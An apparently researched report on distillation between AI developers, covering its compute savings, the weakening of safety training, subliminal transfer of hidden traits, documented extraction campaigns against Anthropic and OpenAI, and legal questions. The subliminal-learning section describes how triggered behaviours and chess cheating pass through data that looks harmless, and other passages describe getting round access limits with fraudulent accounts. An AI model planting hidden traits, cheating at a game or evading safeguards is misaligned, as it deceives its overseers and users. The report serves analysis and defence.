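Two developers who train on the same teacher model's outputs can get very different results. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a training set, most of them with R1 as the teacher. Each time they changed one step, generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model. The choice of questions mattered a great deal, and the best set of coding questions beat the worst by 17 points on average. Collecting up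 to sixteen answers per question was a good way to enlarge the training set, but filtering out the teacher's bad answers brought no significant gain.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, was a better teacher than R1, even though it scores lower on several tests, by 23 points on one of them. Students trained on its answers did better on average than students trained on R1's, by 1.9 points when the teachers answered coding questions and 2.6 when they answered mathematics questions. A third teacher, from Microsoft, was more than 10 points worse than either. Lambert says that the leading open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, surprising model often works best. A follower that loses access to a leading closed model may therefore lose little if an open model teaches nearly as well. In that case, the closed model's but-for contribution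 is small, even if the follower used it heavily.

The project's final model, trained on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, averaged 55.3% across twelve benchmarks. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs averaged 42.9%. Two other teams had trained that DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning, and their models averaged 52.9% and 51.6%. Better examples and further reinforcement learning thus each added around 10 points over the score of a model that had already learned from a strong one.

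*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a longer open training recipe. The developers first fine-tuned their model on examples that included long reasoning traces written by other models. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning. Scores improved at every stage, and extending the reinforcement learning improved them further.

### How much compute distillation saves

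Epoch AI tried in April 2026 to turn such results into one number. It estimated that distillation could let a follower approach a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It relied on three comparisons:

- R1's students needed several times less pre-training compute to reach their scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times less or better on MATH, a set of competition problems.
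- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on six times fewer tokens. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on what it contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models run so fast that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the full models. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56% of the time.

The comparisons measure different things (compute, tokens or parameters), and Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. The mini models are weak evidence about competitors, because OpenAI can see its own models' probabilities and a rival can't. The R1 comparison is more relevant, because an outside customer could train a model the same way if the provider showed the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated text, although Epoch AI describes the students as having learned from R1's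 probabilities. The training used only about 4 billion tokens, fewer than some followers have reportedly collected from closed models.

The savings are largest for narrow skills. R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME mathematics exam, three times as much as the much larger GPT-4o. On GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, it scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o scored 49.9%. OpenAI's mini models similarly do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its breadth of ability. Judging a follower only by its mathematics scores could therefore lead to overestimating what it had taken from the leader.

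### The growing part of reinforcement learning

Distillation usually comes early in post-training. Lambert wrote in August 2026 that developers use it mainly to give a model its first examples of reasoning, often around a million prompts. They then generate and filter more data, often with their own model, and train further with extensive reinforcement learning. He argues that as this later work has grown, distillation has come to account for less of a model's final performance. He expects it to help most when a developer enters a field where others are far ahead, such as research-level physics. A dangerous skill that only one developer's model had would be a similar case, so distillation could matter more for that skill than for general ability.

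Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, argues that Chinese developers would not slow down much if they lost access to American models. A model must solve a few problems before reinforcement learning can improve it, but a developer could get it to that point by sampling many answers and keeping the correct ones, or by paying human experts to write out their reasoning, as American companies already do. In his view, the harder problems are building varied practice tasks and reliable ways to check answers, and training on another model's outputs solves neither.

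DeepSeek's experience supports his view for large models. Its 671-billion-parameter model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without first being fine-tuned on reasoning traces. But its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains. A follower with a strong base model could therefore learn to reason without a teacher model, but one with a small model might not be able to. For the stronger follower, distillation saves time and money, so the originator mainly helps it gain the capability sooner. Neither Lambert nor Millidge measures how much sooner.

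### Whether safeguards transfer

A student model can learn some of its teacher's safety behavior. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's conversations wrote less toxic text than their base models and learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. But those base models had little safety training for distillation to weaken. Followers now often start with a model that already refuses harmful requests, and distillation can weaken those refusals.

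Training a student model on another model's outputs can weaken its safety training even if nobody includes harmful examples. The experiments in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) used only harmless instructions, and students from several model families became more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers updated only a small set of added weights, but they expect a similar effect, perhaps of a different size, when developers retrain the whole model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilling reasoning ability systematically weakened safety training in the resulting models.

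Training a model on another model's refusals can also make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained students on safe refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini to make them harder to jailbreak in several languages. The students became easier to jailbreak, and their mathematics scores fell. The researchers suggest that the students copied the refusals without the reasoning behind them, magnified the teacher's small weaknesses and lost some of their earlier safety training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines students that learned to reason about safety rules. They remained less safe than their teachers, and a more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Some of the students' unsafe answers came from habits of the original base model.

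Other behaviours change unevenly. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models gave toxic answers to harmless prompts 20% of the time, compared with 18% for ordinary instruction-trained models. The distilled models agreed with stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). But in one test that tried to extract private information, they leaked it half the time, while the instruction-trained models nearly always did.

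R1 shows why students miss much of a teacher's protection. DeepSeek gave R1 safety training on 106,000 labelled examples, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that no such training is documented for R1's students. DeepSeek also runs a separate system that checks its service's inputs and outputs. When DeepSeek's testers used known tricks to get around refusals, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without that system and 4.3% with it. Like other added safeguards, the system stays on DeepSeek's servers, so a student's developer has to build its own.

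### Whether hidden traits transfer

A student may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes their procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and filter out any references to owls. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. This student names owls as its favourite animal more often than a control trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

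The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers pushes the student in the same direction. When they trained Qwen models on numbers from OLMo models, and OLMo models on numbers from Qwen models, preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer. The effect is unreliable even between copies of the same model, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found large differences between traits.

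Even so, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, got more than simple preferences to transfer. They taught a model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved its letter counting from 27% to 60%, compared with the teacher's 95%. A student with a different base model gained nothing. In another experiment, the teacher switched to French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on number sequences, yet answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on the others. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

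Students learned much more when they had the teacher's probabilities for each token, as the chess students and the main French-speaking students did. When the researchers ran the French experiment with text alone, they needed 50 times as many number sequences, and the rate peaked at 17%. On a harder task, predicting the outputs of a small random network, the student learned part of the skill from probabilities but only the format of the answers from text.

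A company that buys text from a rival's closed model usually has a different base model and cannot see the rival model's output probabilities, so subliminal learning is unlikely to transfer much to the company's own model. It is more plausible when a follower builds on an open-weight model and trains it on outputs from another model with the same base. A hidden flaw could then spread through data that looks harmless on inspection. If a teacher's answers openly contain bad advice or biased reasoning, however, a student with any base model can learn to imitate them.

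### What small experiments leave open about frontier training

In DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model, the base model scored about 17% on the AIME, 47% after reinforcement learning and 73% after distillation. DeepSeek did not report a score after both. It chose to stop after distillation, though it noted that reinforcement learning could raise the distilled models' scores substantially. Frontier followers do both, and a long period of reinforcement learning might erase the head start from distillation or build on it. Which of these happens could greatly change the originator's share of the credit.

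The students were also small, and most of the tests had answers that a program could check. A large gain in competition mathematics is weak evidence about whether a frontier-sized model would learn to run a cyberattack or plan laboratory work from another model's text. R1 and QwQ-32B differ from typical closed teachers because they show their full reasoning, and a follower that gets only final answers might learn much less.

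A comparison without a teacher is also becoming harder to make. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately train its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but found that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its reinforcement-learning results may include some spillover from OpenAI. To reduce this problem, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22% on the AIME, compared with 8% for the ordinary version of that model, so it could learn some reasoning without copying traces. Reasoning traces have since spread across the internet, and Millidge doubts that even Microsoft, which set out to train a recent model without them, managed to remove them all.

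## Records of distillation between competing developers

A provider such as Anthropic knows which requests it answered, and a follower knows what it trained its model on. Nobody has published both kinds of information for the same case. The public record consists mostly of providers' counts, government accusations and what followers have chosen to disclose.

### Sixteen million exchanges

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company concluded that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and 13 million to MiniMax.

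DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out step-by-step reasoning for answers that were already complete. It also asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot's requests covered coding, data analysis, computer use and images, while MiniMax's focused on coding and using software tools.

Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. If this account is accurate, MiniMax valued the newest model's outputs.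 But Anthropic could not see MiniMax's training run, so it can't tell from its logs how many of the answers MiniMax used or what MiniMax's model learned from them.

The count could also overstate or understate distillation. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Anthropic did not specify whether the requests came through its developer interface, its chat app or its programming tool, Claude Code. When engineers use Claude Code to write their company's software, no model learns from it. But Anthropic could count only the campaigns it had noticed on its own models.

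### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert estimated the number of tokens by assuming that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. Moonshot and MiniMax made a combined 16.4 million exchanges, which gives 164 to 410 billion tokens, close to his published range of 150 to 400 billion. His guess about the length of an exchange is plausible for coding sessions in which a model reads files and runs tools, but probably too high for a short question about politics.

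For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which Lambert helped to build, had 20 billion tokens. He thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek's whole fine-tuning set for R1 had 6.4 billion tokens.

The same multiplication can be applied to two other published counts. Google documented more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract its models' reasoning, according to CNAS. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote to two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this the largest known campaign against it (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately respond.

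| Campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Tokens, at 10,000–25,000 each | Relative to Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, against Google | 100,000 | 1–2.5 billion | About a twentieth to an eighth |
| DeepSeek, against Anthropic | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Less than a fifth |
| Moonshot, against Anthropic | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 2 to 4 times |
| MiniMax, against Anthropic | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 6 to 16 times |
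| Alibaba, against Anthropic | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 14 to 36 times |

CNAS argues that the February total would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude" even if it were divided among the three companies, but an even split would make each share about 8 to 21 times as large as that set. The actual split was very uneven, and DeepSeek's share comes out smaller than the set it used for R1.

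A large number of tokens may yield little training data. Lambert says that most distillation uses the teacher to process and refine data the follower already has, which takes many tokens and leaves only a few good ones to train on. For example, when the teacher grades an answer, the follower may keep only the score. But a small amount of data can matter a lot. Hu and colleagues found that training on 920 answers from R1 greatly improved a strong base model's performance in mathematics. The token estimates therefore roughly indicate how much text a follower could have copied, but are a poor guide to how much its model improved.

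### Accusations from OpenAI and the US government

In January 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a cheaply trained model, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected outputs. Google described similar activity but did not name the companies responsible.

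The White House took up the charge in April with a memo on "industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, also doubted that the abilities of distilled models would hold up over time. In July, according to Hamit's *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (2026), Kratsios made the much more specific claim that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop its new flagship, Kimi K3.

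Some experts questioned whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models launched so close together. Anthropic had also disabled worldwide access to its newest models after the Commerce Department restricted them on 12 June, and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used some of Fable's outputs, because developers can add fine-tuning data late in training, but it would have had very little time to build a model around them.

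On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory about Chinese developers' distillation of American models. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies from Anthropic's February post. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the data acquired by distillation.

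The advisory goes further than the companies' posts by listing teacher models for each follower. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), these include GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Fable 5 for K3, and Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. But some of the listed models don't fit the dates given. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, yet the twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, well after DeepSeek had released V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period they gave.

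The lists also mix different kinds of use. One of Moonshot's supposed teachers is GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released publicly under a permissive licence. The entry for MiniMax includes its use of Claude Code for internal programming. The agencies infer that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these are measures of effort, and a company can put a lot of effort into something that contributes only part of the result.

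China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were baseless. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), and accused Washington of a double standard.

### What followers disclose about themselves

Researchers' published training methods are better evidence of how they used a teacher model's outputs. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 article in The Straits Times. They found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

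In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Alibaba researchers reported in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for one expensive answer and can then reuse it many times.

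These records show that the practice is common and that the teams considered it useful. But they mostly concern small or specialised models, and the teacher models were often at least a year old when a paper appeared. Cheung (2026) makes a similar point in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* about dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, which describe experiments on the leading models of 2023 and 2024. None of this shows how much of a flagship model's training data came from a competitor.

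American companies also distil each other's models. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil from one another (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

Western developers also learn from Chinese models. Guha and colleagues, for example, used R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B as teachers. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* that American companies' own research reports disclose that they "extensively distilled Chinese models". The comparison leaves out permission, since R1 and QwQ-32B have licences that allow others to train on their outputs and Claude does not. But permission makes no difference to where a model's abilities came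 from, because a student model learns the same things from a given set of answers whether or not its developer was allowed to collect them.

According to AI Under Heaven, Zhang Yiming, the founder of the large Chinese developer ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling any model that ByteDance had not made. ByteDance had used OpenAI's products for distillation before it banned distilling closed models in 2023, so the new ban mainly adds other companies' open models. One press report attributes the decision to fear of the White House. Another paraphrases Zhang as arguing that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, so a company that relies on it may keep narrowing the gap but will struggle to get ahead.

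### Does distillation explain the followers' progress?

CNAS believes that distillation matters a great deal, mainly because of how the companies behave. It argues that these are skilled firms in a highly competitive market, and that using distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not help them. CNAS adds that some Chinese researchers describe the practice as a dependence. Wang Xiang of Fudan University, for instance, has said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts.

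The companies' behaviour shows that the outputs are worth more to them than they cost, but the outputs may not cost much. Lambert explains that a company with plenty of money but too few chips can in effect rent a rival's compute by paying for answers, without committing to a huge data centre. That would be worthwhile even for a modest improvement. CNAS uses Lambert's token estimate, but he drew a milder conclusion from it. He thought this volume of tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he would not call distillation a crucial factor, and he thought the benefit would be hard to measure as time gained on the leader.

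People with direct knowledge of the industry also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Cheung, who documents Chinese distillation research in detail and considers it a threat, still calls its role important but "not decisive".

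Much of the dispute is about what the followers would do without distillation. CNAS points out that China has few companies that sell expert-written training data, and takes this as a sign that its developers depend on American models instead. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, made the same observation after visiting most of the leading Chinese laboratories. One team told his group that it had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor. But Xu thinks a data industry is easy to build once there is demand for one, so the end of distillation would be a temporary setback. If CNAS is right about how heavily followers use American outputs and Xu is right about how easily they could replace them, then the originators' but-for contribution is large but temporary.

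Xu also expected the setback to fall mainly on independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, because developers inside large technology groups have data from their other businesses. But Anthropic accused Alibaba, which has plenty of its own data, of the biggest campaign of all.

Sokhansanj uses DeepSeek to test how much distillation matters, because it made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did and is still among China's strongest developers. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next major model and were probably the work of a small team. DeepSeek is weaker evidence against the importance of distillation than these figures suggest, because Anthropic counted only what it detected on its own service. OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek of distillation, and the US agencies list Google's and xAI's models among those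 it distilled. Even 150,000 exchanges are about 160 times as many as the 920 examples that Hu and colleagues needed. DeepSeek's experience does show that more distillation does not always produce a better model.

The other companies' results are consistent with this. MiniMax made almost four times as many detected exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and then K2.6 each became the top open-weight model on a widely used index, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because there are so few companies and they all have different base models, staff and chips. A company that is further behind may also distil more because it has more to gain.

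Outsiders can't test this directly, but the followers could. MiniMax could train smaller versions of its model with and without Claude's outputs and compare them. It may already have done so, since developers routinely test which data helps. But it has no reason to publish the result, because a large gain from Claude's outputs would support the American accusations, and a small one would give Anthropic's customers and investors less reason to worry about a Chinese rival.

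Sokhansanj suggests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study the question using more than benchmark scores. The centre could test whether distillation specifically improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. ByteDance's ban might also provide a rough natural experiment. If its models keep pace with those of rivals that still distil, a company with ByteDance's data and money can probably replace competitors' outputs, though a smaller company might find this much harder.

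### Models that call themselves Claude

When a model introduces itself by another model's name, as Kimi K3 did soon after its launch, people often take this as proof of distillation. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a study from the MATS research programme, reports that on 17 July K3 answered "Claude" in 4 of 10 attempts when asked directly who it was, with no other instructions. Three days later it gave its own name every time, which suggests that Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers.

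Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found the same pattern with better controls. Models from the Qwen and GPT families never claimed to be Claude in 48 attempts each. K3 did, but mostly in response to one wording of the question. When he wrote the start of K3's answer, K3 also completed the dated version names that Anthropic gives to Claude models, which the Claude models themselves do not use.

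This is suggestive, but the web is now full of Claude's answers and articles about Claude, so a model can pick up the name from ordinary web pages. DeepSeek, for example, found OpenAI's answers in its own web data. The MATS researchers therefore also checked whether models wrote and behaved like Claude. When they told K3 that it was Claude, its style and behaviour barely changed. It seldom used the phrases that mark Claude's honest answers, and Greenblatt thought its hidden reasoning looked more like that of OpenAI's models. By contrast, when Z.AI's GLM 5.2 was told that it was Claude, its use of one of Claude's typical phrases rose from 12% to 42% of answers. But it also overused expressions that Claude rarely writes in the same situations, as if it had learned a caricature. The researchers concluded that a model's claim to be Claude does not prove distillation.

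Watermarks might be better evidence of distillation. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in its model's text, and traces of it can carry over into a model trained on that text. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models, as Cheung notes. A watermark is less likely than a name to appear by coincidence, but a model can also pick up traces of one from web pages that contain watermarked text, and those traces don't show how much the model learned.

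### Second-hand distillation

Distillation is even harder to trace when a third developer trains on the outputs of a model that learned from a competitor's. Suppose developer B buys developer A's outputs, trains a model on them and releases the weights, and developer C then trains on that model's answers. A's logs contain B's requests but none of C's. C's records contain only a lawful download of B's weights, and C may not know that A was involved.

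If C's model rises from 40 to 60 points on a test after learning from B's, A's share of the 20-point gain could be anywhere from none to all of it. It is none if C's model would have improved just as much had B's model been trained without A's outputs, and all if everything useful in B's model's answers came from A. To measure A's share, B would have to retrain its model without A's outputs, and C would then have to retrain its own model on the result.

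CNAS worries about this happening among Chinese developers, and Kimi K3 could become such a teacher. It scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the same index, and Moonshot planned to release its weights. American developers can use the open weights too. If the White House is right about K3, an American company that trains on K3's outputs could gain some of Claude's abilities without sending Anthropic a request.

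Second-hand distillation can also carry abilities into uses that the original developer forbids. Cheung found that most published Chinese work on distillation for public security starts from Chinese models, and believes that many of these were built partly by distilling Western ones. In one project, engineers at a state-owned electronics group shrank large security models to run inside street cameras that pick out faces in a crowd. Some of that ability may come from an American company's model, but much of it may come from Chinese work on image recognition, and no public record shows how much came from each.

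### What providers can do

Providers can withhold the reasoning trace. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped displaying Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation. A follower then has to train on answers alone, or on reasoning that the teacher model reconstructs afterwards, which may not match how the model reached the answer.

Developers can also warn each other. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum in April 2026, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This helps because when a follower spreads its requests over several providers, each provider sees only some of them. CNAS reports that uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law slows such cooperation, and that xAI was not a member of the forum. It proposes that companies exchange coded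 fingerprints of suspicious prompts, so that two providers could find out that they had received the same prompts without disclosing any customer's text.

The US agencies recommend more aggressive responses to suspected distillation, such as shortening the model's reasoning, varying its style or quietly sending the requests to a weaker model. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that every common method of distillation also has innocent uses, so a provider that guesses wrong would give a paying customer worse answers without telling them. Lambert doubts that companies can prevent distillation altogether as long as they sell general access to their best models. They could offer those models only inside their own products, but he expects no leading company to stop selling access.

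### Whether distillation is legal

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models, so a follower that does this without permission usually breaks a contract. American officials often call it theft. Sokhansanj argues that current US law mostly doesn't support them. An AI system cannot be an author under copyright law, and distillation does not copy the software behind the model. Trade-secret law protects information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, whereas anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs. A trade-secret claim would be stronger if a follower had obtained the full hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj saw no evidence of this in July. Two months later the agencies listed extracting reasoning among the companies' tactics, but a court would still have to decide whether reasoning that a model writes out on request is the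 secret itself.

Computer-access law is more promising for providers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the main federal statute narrowly, so a customer who only breaks the terms of use has generally not committed an offence. A company that returns under false identities after a provider cuts it off may have committed one. The legal risk therefore depends on how the follower gained access. If two followers collected the same answers and built equally dangerous models, only the one that lied about its identity might be liable.

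Osmonbekov (2026) reports that export controls do not currently cover unauthorised distillation, and CNAS explains that the Commerce Department does not treat access to a model over the internet as a controlled item. A bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April 2026, and Bessent has threatened sanctions. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University whose work Cheung describes, has proposed that China let its developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee, even if the foreign companies object. The originators would receive some payment, but they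 would have no say in who distilled their models or what safeguards the new models had.

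## How fast published methods have been reproduced

A follower that cannot buy a rival's outputs can still learn from what the rival makes public. Some developers publish their full method, including the design, the training procedure and the important settings. Others describe only the main ideas, or announce a model and reveal little except that it works. The dates of later models show how quickly others caught up in each case, but not how much the disclosure helped them.

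### Full recipes

In June 2017, a team at Google published the architecture, training settings and code for the transformer, the neural network design behind almost every current language model. The team's larger model took three and a half days to train on eight chips, so many university groups could repeat the work. A year later, OpenAI used the design in its first GPT model, which it trained for about a month on eight chips. Google's result was in translation, while OpenAI trained part of the design to predict the next word in books, then adapted the model to other tasks. Because OpenAI was not trying to reproduce Google's result, the one-year gap mostly reflects how long a second company took to find a new use for the transformer.

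GPT-3 was far more expensive to copy. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier completed for Rethink Priorities in 2022, traces how other developers tried to match the model after OpenAI described it in May 2020. OpenAI had published the architecture, training process and settings, but not the weights. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 itself and took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, whose accuracy was about 2% lower on average. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

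Compute was the main obstacle to reproduction, followed by a shortage of people who had trained such large models before. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute, including trial and error, and Meta about $6 million. Meta spent less partly because it used newer chips, which were up to six times more efficient.

The published details helped some followers more than others. Cottier estimates that EleutherAI saved about a month by copying GPT-3's settings but lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training code. Meta, with more staff and money, lost only two weeks for the same reason. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips but, according to Rethink Priorities, lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. They could have learned much of that from a convincing demonstration,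 without a detailed paper.

Publication dates can also make a follower look slower than it was. DeepMind had trained Gopher by December 2020 but did not publish a paper about it until December 2021, so an outsider would have measured a lag of 19 months instead of seven.

### A partial report: AlphaFold 2

At the end of 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. DeepMind outlined the method at the contest's conference and published it in full on 15 July 2021. The same day, a group led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

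*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five ideas from DeepMind's presentation of AlphaFold 2 that the academic team tried to combine. One was using attention, the main mechanism in transformers, to relate distant parts of a protein. Another was training the whole network at once, from sequence to finished structure. The team did not know the detailed architecture or exactly how DeepMind had trained it, so they experimented with many arrangements. They also added their own idea of having the network work on the three-dimensional structure from the start, alongside the sequence and the distances between its parts.

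By mid-May 2021, less than six months after the CASP14 conference, RoseTTAFold was running in a continuous blind test, where it beat the other servers over the next five weeks. On the CASP14 proteins, it averaged about 80% on a standard measure of structural similarity, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, according to figures that Epoch AI read off the published charts. Baek and colleagues trained it for four weeks on 64 chips, using about half of AlphaFold 2's compute by Epoch AI's estimate. They suspected that limited hardware explained part of the gap in accuracy.

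This group was unusually well prepared, since it had come second in the contest. A weaker group with the same conference notes might have taken much longer.

### Little more than the news: o1

OpenAI revealed even less about o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to work through problems step by step, and that results improved with more training and more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the algorithm or the data, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Alibaba previewed a reasoning model, QwQ, in November. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1.

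R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in mid-December. By that comparison, DeepSeek was about five weeks behind in competition mathematics. The two models were also close in competitive programming, but R1 correctly answered 30% of a set of obscure factual questions, compared with 47% for o1.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the main reinforcement-learning runs took less than twelve days in total on 512 chips. At rental prices, those runs and the chip time for generating training data would have cost $294,000. That figure leaves out the base model, earlier experiments on smaller models, and salaries. Epoch AI estimates that R1, including its base model, took about a tenth of o1's compute, though Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative.

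Epoch AI compares the rush after such a demonstration to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had shown it was possible. Such a demonstration can even determine which field a company enters. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before ChatGPT led DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to commit to language models. OpenAI could hardly have prevented that spillover without withholding ChatGPT.

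| Advance | What outsiders learned | Follower's model | Time | Follower's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | Full recipe and code | OpenAI's first GPT | 12 months | Eight chips for a month |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Method and settings | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months | Not compared |
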